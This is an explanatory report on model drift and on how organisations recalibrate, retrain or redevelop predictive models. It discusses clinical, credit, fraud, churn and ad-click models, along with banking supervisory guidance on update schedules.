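They then tested the possible reasons separately. With the validation and test sets unchanged, moving the training data closer to the test period improved performance. Moving the validation set from the end of the available data to the beginning reduced performance, but by much less than the newer training data improved it. So it was better to use the newest cases for training than for validation. Random selection gave less stable results, and they designed a time-based split that performed about as well with less variation.

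This is good evidence that models on industrial data lose performance as their training data get older, but it doesn't show which kind of drift is responsible. Training on recent cases would help after real drift, because those cases reflect the new relationship. It would also help a misspecified model after virtual drift, because recent cases resemble the ones the model will be used on next. Cai and Ye treat temporal shift as a mixture of both. In lending, the label delay also limits how recent the training data can be.

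Cai and Ye improved the models further by giving them the date, expressed as a trend and a set of seasonal cycles. Unlike a bare date, these cycles repeat, so a model trained on several Decembers can learn how December differs. The model can then predict some of the changes that would look like real drift if it had no dates.

### Losses hidden in the average

An average loss in performance can hide a much larger loss in part of the population. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method for finding such groups. The analyst first sets the minimum group size and the largest acceptable loss. SHIFT then uses part of the data to find the group that appears to have suffered most, and the rest to test whether that group's loss exceeds the limit. The test needs separate data because the worst-looking of many groups will look bad partly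 by chance. SHIFT tests separately for changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y|X), since the two may harm different people. If either test finds a problem, a second stage looks for a small set of variables that could explain it.

Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicted public health insurance coverage, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a group that made up about half of the Louisiana population. Retraining the model for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, and an update aimed at the affected group and its demographic variables raised it to 0.748. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain. Retraining for everyone also appeared to make predictions worse for some people whom the original model had served well.

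SHIFT can miss harmful drift, so a negative result is only limited reassurance. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a harmful change in the inputs 94% of the time but a harmful change in P(Y|X) only 56% of the time. The competing methods detected both less often. A lender with few defaults in each group would be even less likely to find real drift that affected only some of its borrowers.

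The second example was a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly. When Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average and by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both the changed inputs and the changed relationship between inputs and outcome. That suggested a difference in the records, and they found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer showed a significant loss from changed inputs in any group.

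## What does recalibration repair, and when must a model be retrained?

Recalibration repairs a model whose predictions are too high or too low but still rank cases in the right order. If drift has changed which cases are riskier than others, the organisation has to retrain the model on newer outcomes, which usually takes much more data than recalibration does.

### The levels of updating

The lighter updates work on the log-odds of a prediction, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The simplest adds the same constant, a, to every prediction's log-odds and is called an intercept shift. The next also multiplies the old log-odds by a slope, b:

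new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Machine-learning engineers call this second update Platt scaling. A slope below 1 draws the predictions closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. In Case B of the invented lending example, predictions of 5% and 15% must become 10% and 15%, so the fitted slope is 0.38.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function of the score that best fits the new outcomes, without assuming a formula. If a group with a higher score has a lower default rate than the group below it, the method merges the two and assigns both their average rate.

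| Update | What the analyst estimates | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | One constant for all predictions | 1 |
| Intercept and slope (Platt scaling) | A constant and a multiplier | 2 |
| Isotonic regression | A probability for each range of scores | Depends on the data |
| Retraining | Every parameter of the existing model | From a handful in a scorecard to millions in a large neural network |
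| Redevelopment | New inputs, a new method and all its parameters | Not fixed in advance |

The first three are forms of recalibration. As long as the slope is positive, they never reverse the order of two cases, although isotonic regression can create ties.

More parameters generally require more data. An analyst can estimate an intercept shift from the predictions and the overall outcome rate, without knowing which individuals defaulted. With 1,000 loans and a default rate of about 13%, chance would typically move the estimated shift by about 0.1, which changes the odds by about 10%. Platt scaling also suits small datasets, according to *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. Isotonic regression tends to overfit, or learn chance patterns in the sample. It is not advisable with far fewer than 1,000 cases, according to a copy, hosted by Gemfury,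 of the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Retraining needs enough cases to estimate every parameter again.

People often say "recalibration" when they mean retraining. For example, *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for Covid-19 patients as "recalibrated/retrained" on a moving window of 2,000 patients. The difference matters because only retraining can change the order in which a model ranks patients.

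### When all the odds change by the same factor

Suppose the odds of default, p / (1 − p), double for both groups of applicants while the mix stays at 80/20. The default rate rises from 5% to 9.5% among salaried applicants and from 15% to 26.1% among the self-employed. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds, so adding ln 2 to the model's intercept corrects both predictions exactly. The Brier score falls from 0.1116 to 0.1075, and the remaining loss is irreducible.

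The analyst finds the constant by raising all the log-odds by the same amount until the average prediction equals the observed default rate, here 12.8%. Multiplying the probabilities by 12.8/7 would also give the right average, but the two predictions would both be slightly wrong, at 9.2% and 27.5%.

A prior shift always changes the odds in this way. Because P(X|Y) stays the same, Bayes' rule gives

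P_new(y|x) = [P_old(x) / P_new(x)] × [P_new(y) / P_old(y)] × P_old(y|x)

The first factor is the same for defaulters and repayers. Dividing the equation for default by the equation for repayment therefore removes it. If π is the old default rate and π′ the new one, the result is

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the earlier prior-shift example, the default rate doubles from 7% to 14%, which multiplies each borrower's odds of default by 2.16. A lender that knows the new overall rate can correct every prediction without refitting the model.

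### Estimating the new outcome rate without outcomes

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate the new rate from unlabelled cases. The analyst starts with the old outcome rate as a guess and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every prediction with the formula above, using the current guess as π′.
2. Average the corrected predictions over the new cases, and use that average as the next guess.

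The procedure is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. Each round adjusts the estimated rate to make the observed inputs more probable, until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a prior shift doubles the odds of default. The overall default rate rises to 13.1%, and the salaried share of applicants falls from 80% to 78.5%. Averaging the old predictions over the new mix of applicants raises the estimated default rate from an initial 7% to 7.15%, and later rounds gradually approach 13.1%. Reaching 13.0% takes more than 100 rounds because employment type is such a weak predictor of default. In their first experiment, Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds.

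That experiment used artificial data with 20 inputs. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of the first class varied. They compared EM with an older method that estimates that share from the classifier's known error rates. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True share of first class | EM estimate | Older method's estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM correction |
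|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

The correction helped most when the classes had become very unequal but made no difference to accuracy at 40% or 60%. An accompanying statistical test detected the change in all 80 test sets that had one and raised no false alarms in the other ten.

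These test sets were built so that only the class shares changed, and the method depends on that assumption. In the doubled-odds example, the mix stays at 80/20, so the average prediction is still 7% and the procedure stops at its first guess and misses the change. The error is worse in Case A, which cannot be a prior shift. A population made up entirely of defaulters comes closest to matching Case A's 50% salaried share, so the estimated default rate rises to 100%, even though the original predictions were right.

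Later work keeps the method but adds conditions. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends calibrating the classifier before applying EM, and shows that temperature scaling, a common one-parameter calibration method, can leave a systematic bias. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts EM among the best methods, but notes that later papers rarely mention one of its original requirements, a reasonably accurate classifier. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the main assumption by dividing each class into hidden subclasses whose shares can change.

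Buckinx and Coussement (2011) compared calibration methods on nine direct-marketing datasets whose outcome rates differed between training and test data. They found that simply rescaling the probabilities was not enough and that a flexible, non-linear adjustment worked best. Correcting the overall rate may therefore leave errors at particular scores.

### When the order reverses

Suppose instead that the default rate among salaried applicants rises from 5% to 20%, while the self-employed rate stays at 15%. The model still ranks salaried applicants as safer, although they are now riskier. The table shows the result of each update, assuming an 80/20 mix of the two groups and enough data to make sampling error negligible.

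| Update | Prediction, salaried | Prediction, self-employed | Reducible loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 0.0180 | 0.47 |
| Intercept shift | 14.6% | 36.5% | 0.0115 | 0.47 |
| Best non-decreasing recalibration | 19% | 19% | 0.0004 | 0.50 |
| Retraining | 20% | 15% | 0 | 0.53 |

The intercept shift corrects the average prediction but more than doubles the estimate for self-employed applicants, which was already right. A non-decreasing recalibration cannot reverse the model's ranking of the two groups to give salaried applicants the higher risk. At best it predicts the overall rate, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 15% = 19%, for everyone, so only retraining can recover both rates.

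Even so, recalibration removes 98% of the reducible loss. With the earlier cutoff of 12%, it also leads to the same decisions as retraining, because the lender should now reject both groups. Recalibration would stop the lender from making salaried loans that lose $80 each on average. Retraining would change the decisions of a lender that earned $180 on a repaid loan and lost $820 on a default, which gives a cutoff of 18%. This lender should accept self-employed applicants, at an average profit of $30 each, but would reject them if the model predicted 19%.

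An unrestricted Platt scaling would also recover both rates here by fitting a negative slope, but only because the model has just two scores. Since the negative slope reverses the ranking, this is not really recalibration. In a model with many inputs, reversing all the scores would usually damage rankings that were still right.

Retraining cannot make up for a missing input, such as job security in the earlier example. The lender would have to add a question about it and redevelop the model. *Learning from drops*, which covers prediction models in cancer research, describes a smaller step called model extension, in which analysts add new predictors to an existing model.

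### What studies of updating have found

In medicine, several models have kept their ability to rank patients by risk while their predicted risks became wrong. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) reports on seven models trained on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested in each of the next nine years. All seven kept this ability but overestimated risk. The error grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the machine-learning ones. Over the period, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

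The same paper describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model was fixed, so its predictions rose because its inputs had changed, towards patients with higher recorded risk. Since a smaller share of patients died, P(Y|X) must have changed as well.

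Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that chooses the simplest update that is accurate enough. In simulations, its choices generally matched the type of drift:

| Simulated change | Update chosen |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Mix of patients | None or a modest recalibration |
| Outcome rate | Intercept shift |
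| Relationship between inputs and outcome | Refitting |

The simpler updates calibrated the model at least as well as more complex ones. On real hospital data, however, small samples sometimes led the test to select a simpler update than later results supported.

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, use a series of likelihood ratio tests, which measure how much better one model fits the new data than another. The analyst first compares a refitted model with the original and keeps the original if refitting gives no significant improvement. Otherwise the analyst compares the refitted model with an intercept shift, then with an intercept and slope update, and stops at the first simpler update that fits about as well.

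They applied the procedure to three medical models:

| Outcome predicted | New patients | Intercept error | Slope | Update chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk prostate cancer | 278 | 2.58 | 1.01 | Intercept shift |
| Death after brain injury | 822 | −0.01 | 1.25 | Refitting |
| Serious bacterial infection in feverish children | 2,019 | −0.18 | 0.96 | Refitting |

In the prostate example, the original model was fitted to data from hospital patients, and the new cases were men whose cancer was found by screening. The intercept was off by 2.58, so the odds of low-risk cancer were about 13 times as high as predicted, but the slope was almost perfect. Refitting would have made the predictions too extreme, and after correction for overfitting, the refitted model explained less of the variation in outcomes than the original model with a shifted intercept.

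The brain-injury example shows why a change in the outcome rate doesn't always require an intercept shift. Deaths were about ten percentage points more common among the new patients, but the intercept error was close to zero because the model's inputs already accounted for the difference. Refitting raised the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85 in this example and from 0.76 to 0.77 in the fever example, which shows that statistical significance doesn't guarantee a useful gain. The fever example is the only one of the three that compares earlier and later patients at the same hospital.

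*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison over time. Ma and colleagues built a score from 14 answers in a 2015 survey of US school students, to identify those who had reported a suicide attempt in the past year, and applied it to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. They then updated the score with different numbers of new responses and repeated each test 50 times. They considered an updated score closely calibrated if its intercept error was at most 0.10 and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table shows how often each method met that standard with 1,000 responses.

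| Update | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | 88% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| Intercept and slope | 84% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Refitting | 22% | 54% | 68% | 70% |

With 250 responses, which typically included only 19 to 27 reported attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. The intercept shift gave a better Brier score than refitting in every repetition. With 4,000 responses, it met the calibration standard at least 98% of the time.

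Updating can also make predictions worse when the model needs no correction. The 2021 predictions were already well calibrated, and updates from small samples mainly added random error. Similarly, in the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method led to worse calibration than leaving the model alone when the event rate was constant.

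These studies favour light updates partly because the models still ranked people well, so refitting had little to improve. Where the relationship has changed more, retraining can improve the ranking itself. For example, retraining raised the AUC of the insurance model that Singh and colleagues moved to Louisiana, which no order-preserving recalibration could have done.

A large bank also has far more outcomes than most of these studies, so overfitting is less of a problem. But even with plentiful data, retraining may not help. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Simon and colleagues of about 13.1 million health visits, in which redeveloping the model every year brought no consistent advantage because the existing model had remained stable.

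### Recent data or enough data

An organisation that retrains a model has to decide how much old data to keep. Keeping more reduces random error but includes cases that no longer reflect current conditions.

Suppose a lender estimates the default rate of one group by averaging its last T years of loans. The group has N loans a year and a default rate of about q, which rises by d a year. The average loan in the window is T/2 years old, so the estimate lags behind by dT/2. Its expected squared error is roughly

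q(1 − q) / (NT) + (dT / 2)²

The first term is random error and the second is the error from outdated data. The total is lowest when

T = [2q(1 − q) / (Nd²)]^(1/3)

If the default rate is about 15% and rises by one percentage point a year, the best window is about 2.3 years for a group with 200 loans a year and about six months for one with 20,000. Label delay makes the data even older. After an abrupt change, the formula no longer applies, and data from before the change may be misleading even when there are few newer cases.

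Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this trade-off on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They trained it on US patients from 2007 to 2009 and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter's data included about 456 patients and 60 deaths. They compared shifting the intercept with refitting all 15 parameters, using one to eight quarters of data. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope near 0 means the predicted differences between patients are almost entirely spurious.

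| Data in each update | AUC, intercept shift | AUC, refitting | Slope, intercept shift | Slope, refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.605 | 0.570 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 2 quarters | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 4 quarters | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 8 quarters | 0.608 | 0.602 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The model without updates had an AUC of 0.603 and a calibration slope of 0.79, but it overestimated risk because mortality had fallen. Shifting the intercept lowered its Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113. Refitting on one quarter of data did not lower the score, and refitting needed eight quarters to reach 0.113. In seven of the 24 quarters, one of the model's risk factors was absent from every patient, so a refit on any of those quarters alone could not estimate its effect. An intercept shift doesn't change how patients are ranked within a quarter, but its AUC varies slightly in the table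 because the calculation pools patients from quarters with different intercepts.

The study makes frequent updating look easier than it would be in practice. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. A hospital would not yet have known the one-year outcomes needed for that update, so it would have had to use patients from at least a year earlier.

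Fine-tuning retrains a model by adjusting its existing parameters to new cases. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that fitting a model only to a small new sample risks overfitting and discards what the old data showed, and fine-tuning avoids some of this. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to turn US census records into numerical features, trained a small neural network on these features in one state, and fine-tuned it with 32 labelled people from another, using 32 more to choose the settings. For public health insurance, this improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest pairs. The results concern differences between places, but they suggest that even a few new outcomes can help after real drift if the model starts from good features.

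### Models that take the data as input

Some newer models separate learning how to predict from learning about a particular dataset. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network that its developers trained once on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it labelled cases and new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without changing its parameters. The user updates the predictions by replacing the labelled cases.

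Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, adapted this approach to data that change over time. They generated artificial tables in which the causal links between variables gradually shifted, and gave the network the time period of each case. The network could then learn to recognise a trend in the labelled examples and extend it into the future, whereas a conventional model trained on the same cases would typically learn an average of past relationships.

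The method was tested on eight artificial and ten real datasets. Compared with the strongest alternatives, it raised accuracy from 0.688 to 0.744 and AUC from 0.786 to 0.832, with better calibration. Fitting and prediction together took 10.9 seconds on average. The datasets were small to moderate in size, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a bank's full loan history. Extending a trend also offers little protection against a sudden change unlike any in the examples.

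Zeng and colleagues found that their fine-tuned networks clearly outperformed the ordinary TabPFN when people's outcomes differed between states. But they gave TabPFN 1,024 examples from the original state and none from the new one, so they didn't test how well it would have done with examples from the new state instead.

Replacing the examples can change every applicant's ranking, so its effect is closer to retraining than to recalibration, even though no parameters change. It avoids most of the computation of an update, but the lender still needs enough recent loans with known outcomes and has to check the new predictions before using them.

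## Why do marketing and finance teams usually update their models on a schedule?

Scheduled updating is best documented in online advertising, where large companies refit some models every day or every week. Banks usually schedule reviews of a model rather than updates, and change the model only if a review finds a reason to. There is little evidence about other marketing models, and some firms seem to keep using old ones without updating them.

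### How common are schedules?

Few studies have asked firms how they update their models. Holtrop, Wieringa and colleagues (2017), in *No Future Without the Past?*, interviewed practitioners who predict churn (which customers will leave a company). Two-thirds said they saved the estimates from an earlier period and applied them unchanged to current customers. These practitioners may still update on a schedule, because a team that builds a new model every January also reuses it unchanged until December. The figure is only a rough guide, because the interviews covered several firms rather than a representative sample.

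Companies' technical papers give more specific schedules. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a click-prediction model that engineers retrain every day. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025) reports weekly training at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. But these companies have enormous amounts of data and automated training, so their schedules are weak evidence of what an ordinary retailer or insurer does.

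Bank supervisors publish detailed guidance on managing models, but it describes good practice, which may differ from what banks do. The claim that teams across marketing and finance "usually" update their models on a schedule is based more on general impressions than on data.

### Credit scorecards

Lenders update credit scorecards slowly because it takes a long time to learn how loans turn out. Suppose a lender builds a scorecard from all the loans it made in 2024. It has to wait until the end of 2025 to see which of them defaulted within 12 months. If building, checking and installing the scorecard take another six months, it goes live in July 2026, when the average loan in its training data is two years old.

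Updating more often would usually help only a little. If the lender refitted the scorecard every month on the latest 12 months of completed outcomes, eleven-twelfths of the loans would be the same as the month before. The new scorecard would usually differ little from the old one, but someone would still have to check it.

The right update also depends on what the bank uses the probability for. To set interest rates, a bank needs to know how many of its new borrowers will default. When it calculates how much capital to hold against losses, it may need an average default rate over good and bad years, so that its requirement doesn't swing with every recession.

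In Case B of the invented lending example, the overall default rate rises from 7% to 11%. If it had been 7% in each of the previous four years, the five-year average would be (4 × 7% + 11%) / 5 = 7.8%. A model for pricing loans should move to 11% if the lender expects the new conditions to last, while a model aligned to the long-run average should move only to 7.8%. Even when it works as intended, the second model will understate defaults in a bad year and overstate them in a good one, so a monitor that compares its predictions with the latest outcomes would raise an alarm in every recession.

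Banks can use a scorecard to rank borrowers and a separate step to convert the scores into probabilities, which lets them recalibrate the probabilities without changing the scorecard.

### What the rules require

The annual schedule in US banking comes partly from SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve asked banks to review each model at least once a year to check whether it was working as intended, but a bank could complete the review without changing the model.

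The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no fixed interval for reviewing or updating a model. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and it replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. According to the guidance, when a model's performance deviates meaningfully from expectations, banks "generally consider" whether "model adjustments, recalibration, or redevelopment" are warranted. The frequency of validation depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and how much data the bank has.

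The guidance also mentions overlays, which are adjustments a bank makes to a model's output without changing the model. For example, a bank might add two percentage points to every predicted default rate while it prepares an update. Between model versions, an overlay can therefore have much the same effect as an intercept shift.

In principle, SR 26-2 is closer to alarm-triggered updating than to scheduled updating, because the reason to act is a deviation in performance. But a bank still has to decide when to check for deviations. If it compares predictions with outcomes every quarter, it follows a schedule even if it updates only some of its models.

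SR 26-2 is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative and agentic AI.

Regulators had already begun to move away from annual deadlines for smaller banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) stressed that community banks could choose how often to validate their models based on their risks. *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied the April guidance, repeats an earlier clarification that community banks do not have to validate models annually. This clarification suggests that some banks had read the older guidance as requiring annual validation.

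The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a separate framework for examiners ("super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI). In a footnote, the OCC (2026) explains that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so an ordinary credit scorecard remains under them. For the newer systems, a bank may match its performance measures and thresholds to the consequences of an error, the system's autonomy and how quickly it changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework also covers models that an outside supplier updates continuously. A bank that relies on one may have to fit its checks around the supplier's schedule.

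Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own estimates of default probability to calculate their capital requirements must review those estimates at least once a year, and whenever new information comes to light. Banks need permission to use their own estimates, and must base them on long-run averages of one-year default rates, generally with at least five years of data. Under the European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines, the review should check whether the latest data would materially change the estimates.

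| Text | Main scope | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of 2011 (SR 11-7) | Banks' models in general | Review at least once a year |
| US guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2) | Traditional models at banks with over $30 billion in assets | No fixed interval |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | Generative and agentic AI at banks | Monitoring suited to the consequences and rate of change |
| EU capital rules | Banks' own default estimates for calculating capital | Review at least once a year |

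None of these texts requires a bank to retrain a model every year. The EU rules may discourage frequent changes, because a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to a model used to calculate its capital requirements. This gives the bank a reason to collect several improvements and submit them together.

The EU's capital rules don't apply to every default model a bank owns. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, for example, a bank estimates expected loan losses from current conditions and forecasts rather than from a long-run average. It may therefore have to update two default probabilities for the same borrower in different ways.

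### Fraud models

Fraud teams have a stronger reason to update often, because criminals change tactics in response to what a bank blocks. Investigators check the most suspicious payments quickly, but the bank learns about most other frauds only later, when customers report them.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. They trained one classifier on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older, more complete records, then combined their predictions. On a large set of real card payments, a substantially higher share of alerts turned out to be fraud with this method than with training on the two kinds of outcome pooled together.

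The difficulty with pooling shows up in a hypothetical bank that handles 100,000 payments a day and has time to investigate only 100 of them. If the bank adds those 100 to a week of older payments with known outcomes, they make up only about 0.014% of the training data. A new type of fraud that appears only in the latest alerts will barely affect a model fitted to the pooled data. But a model trained only on the alerts would learn almost nothing about ordinary payments, because investigators see mainly suspicious ones.

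A fraud team therefore has new information every day, but most of its recent outcomes are still missing. Daily updates can help the team respond to the frauds that investigators find, but they can't reveal a new tactic that the current model never flags, at least until customers complain.

### Pricing options

Traders in options and other derivatives use "calibration" to mean adjusting a pricing model's parameters until it reproduces current market prices. In scorecard terms, this is closer to retraining than to recalibration.

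An option to buy a share at a fixed price is worth more when the share price is likely to move a lot. The standard Black–Scholes model measures this with volatility, σ, the only one of its main inputs that nobody can read directly from the market or the contract. If the fixed price is close to the current share price and interest rates are low, the option's value is approximately

0.4 × S × σ × √T

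where S is the share price and T is the time left in years. With a share price of $100, three months left and a volatility of 20%, the option is worth about 0.4 × 100 × 0.20 × 0.5 = $4. If the market price rises to $5 while the share price stays the same, the trader raises the volatility in the model to 25%.

A trading desk gets its labels without delay, because the market price is the value its model has to match. The desk also has to value its positions every day, so it has good reason to refit the model at least that often. Waiting for a drift alarm before refitting would save little.

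Black–Scholes with a free volatility parameter could match almost any plausible price for a single option, so a good fit to today's prices does not prove that the model is right. The model assumes that volatility stays constant over the option's life, so needing a different value every day is evidence that it is misspecified. Banks can use richer models that fit many options at once, but the parameters of those models may also change from day to day. Regular refitting keeps the quoted prices up to date but does not remove the underlying error.

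### How fast churn models lose accuracy

Marketing teams often use a churn model to choose which customers receive an offer to stay. The ranking of customers matters most for this purpose, so recalibration alone would not change whom the team contacts.

Risselada, Verhoef and Bijmolt (2010), in *Staying Power of Churn Prediction Models*, tested how long such rankings remain useful. They used customer records from a Dutch internet provider and a Dutch health insurer. The internet data covered January to September 2006, divided into four equal periods of just over two months, and the insurance data covered 2004 to 2006. The researchers fitted logistic regressions and classification trees in each period, then tested them on later periods. They also tried bagging, which averages many models fitted to random resamples of the data.

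Bagged trees predicted best overall, but every method lost accuracy over time. The large drop came two periods (roughly four to five months) after training for the internet provider, and after one year for the insurer. Bagging improved the trees' predictions but did not clearly keep them accurate for longer. The researchers recommended using a churn model for no more than one period after the one it was trained on.

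They measured success by top-decile lift, which is the churn rate among the 10% of customers with the highest scores divided by the rate among all customers. If 5% of all customers leave but 10% of the top group do, the lift is 2. Risselada (2012), in *Analyzing Behavior in Customer Relationships Accounting for Customer-to-Customer Interactions*, reports that a newer model put 20% more churners in the top group on average. The old model's performance was therefore about 17% lower than the newer one's (1/1.2 is about 0.83), not 20% lower as Holtrop and colleagues describe it.

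The internet provider's models also show a change in the relationship between the inputs and whether customers leave. Only 4 of 25 estimated effects were statistically significant in all four periods. The table gives some of the logistic regression estimates as odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of leaving with those of a reference group when the other inputs are the same.

| Group and reference group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
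|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-speed connection, compared with slow | 2.19 | 1.02 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Fast connection, compared with slow | 2.46 | 1.49 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Cheapest phone plan, compared with standard | 2.16 | 2.81 | 2.51 | 1.58 |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with 25 to 35 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

At the start of 2006, the odds of leaving were more than twice as high for customers with medium-speed connections as for those with slow ones. By the third period, they were 41% lower than for customers with slow connections. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. The effects of old age and a cheap phone plan changed much less.

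Risselada attributes such changes to the market, especially growing price competition, which these models did not include. Virtual drift could also have altered some estimates, because a misspecified model's coefficients depend on the mix of customers.

The insurance results are harder to interpret. The insurer's models, unlike the provider's, did not have a separate validation sample in every period. Overfitting may therefore have inflated the insurer's initial results, which would exaggerate the drop in the following year. The Netherlands also introduced a new compulsory health insurance system in January 2006, and many people changed insurer. Three types of insurance package that were associated with lower churn in 2004 were associated with higher churn in 2006. This reversal probably reflects an abrupt change in the market more than steady ageing of the models.

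An earlier churn-modelling contest, which looked only one period ahead, seemed to favour keeping models for longer. Neslin and colleagues reported in 2006 that its models performed about as well in the next period as in the first. Risselada and colleagues also found that bagged trees identified high-risk customers about as well one period ahead, but the larger losses in performance for the internet provider appeared later.

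They advised firms to select the inputs afresh each time instead of just re-estimating the old model. Their own comparison supports this only indirectly, because they supplied the same set of inputs in every period. The 20% gain therefore came from newer data and estimates, so it shows that retraining was worthwhile but not how much redeveloping the model would add.

Firms can also reduce the loss by building models that change gradually. Holtrop and colleagues divided customers into hidden segments and used a Kalman filter, a method that adjusts the previous estimates as each new batch of data arrives. Their model lost only 1% to 3% of its accuracy in later periods. They contrast this with the 20% figure from the earlier study, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different data.

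The main aim of using a Kalman filter to update the model was to protect customers' privacy. The internet provider that supplied some of the data kept customer records for only a year, and a firm can't refit a conventional model to records it has deleted. The Kalman filter needs only the old parameters and the new records. A firm that deletes data at fixed intervals has a practical reason to update before each deletion, whether or not it has detected drift.

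### Ad clicks

Websites can retrain click models quickly because users either click on an advert soon after seeing it or almost certainly never will. There is still a small delay because not clicking leaves no record, so the system has to wait for a set time before it counts an advert as ignored.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), by He and colleagues, is a well-known study of how fresh training data should be. They trained models on one day of data and tested them on each of the following days, and performance fell as the gap grew. Moving from weekly to daily training reduced normalised entropy by about 1%. Normalised entropy is the model's average logarithmic loss divided by the loss from always predicting the overall click rate, so lower is better.

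A 1% improvement was valuable to a company that showed adverts to hundreds of millions of people a day. But fresher data mattered less than a good choice of inputs and model. For example, combining decision trees with logistic regression improved predictions by more than 3% over using either alone. The trees could take more than a day to train, so the researchers suggested updating the two parts of the model on different schedules, the trees every day or two and the logistic regression almost continuously.

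More recent systems still lose accuracy within days. *X-split Argus* tested a model with fixed weights on days that began zero to four days after its last training data. Even with each user's history kept up to date, the model's advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. If that rate continued, a month's delay would reduce the advantage by about 1.5 points.

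They responded by fine-tuning the model every day on the latest three days of outcomes. Preparing the data, then training and installing the new version, leaves a gap of one to two days before it makes predictions. The extra computing is small compared with what running the model continuously requires. They found a larger improvement when there was no gap, which suggests that more frequent updates might help.

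Updating the inputs and updating the model are separate tasks. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) examines an advertising system that condenses each user's past behaviour into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model can use. The system lost 0.38 points of its measured gain when the embeddings were five days old, and 3.40 points when the model that produced them was six months old. The paper concludes that an outdated model does much more damage than outdated embeddings.

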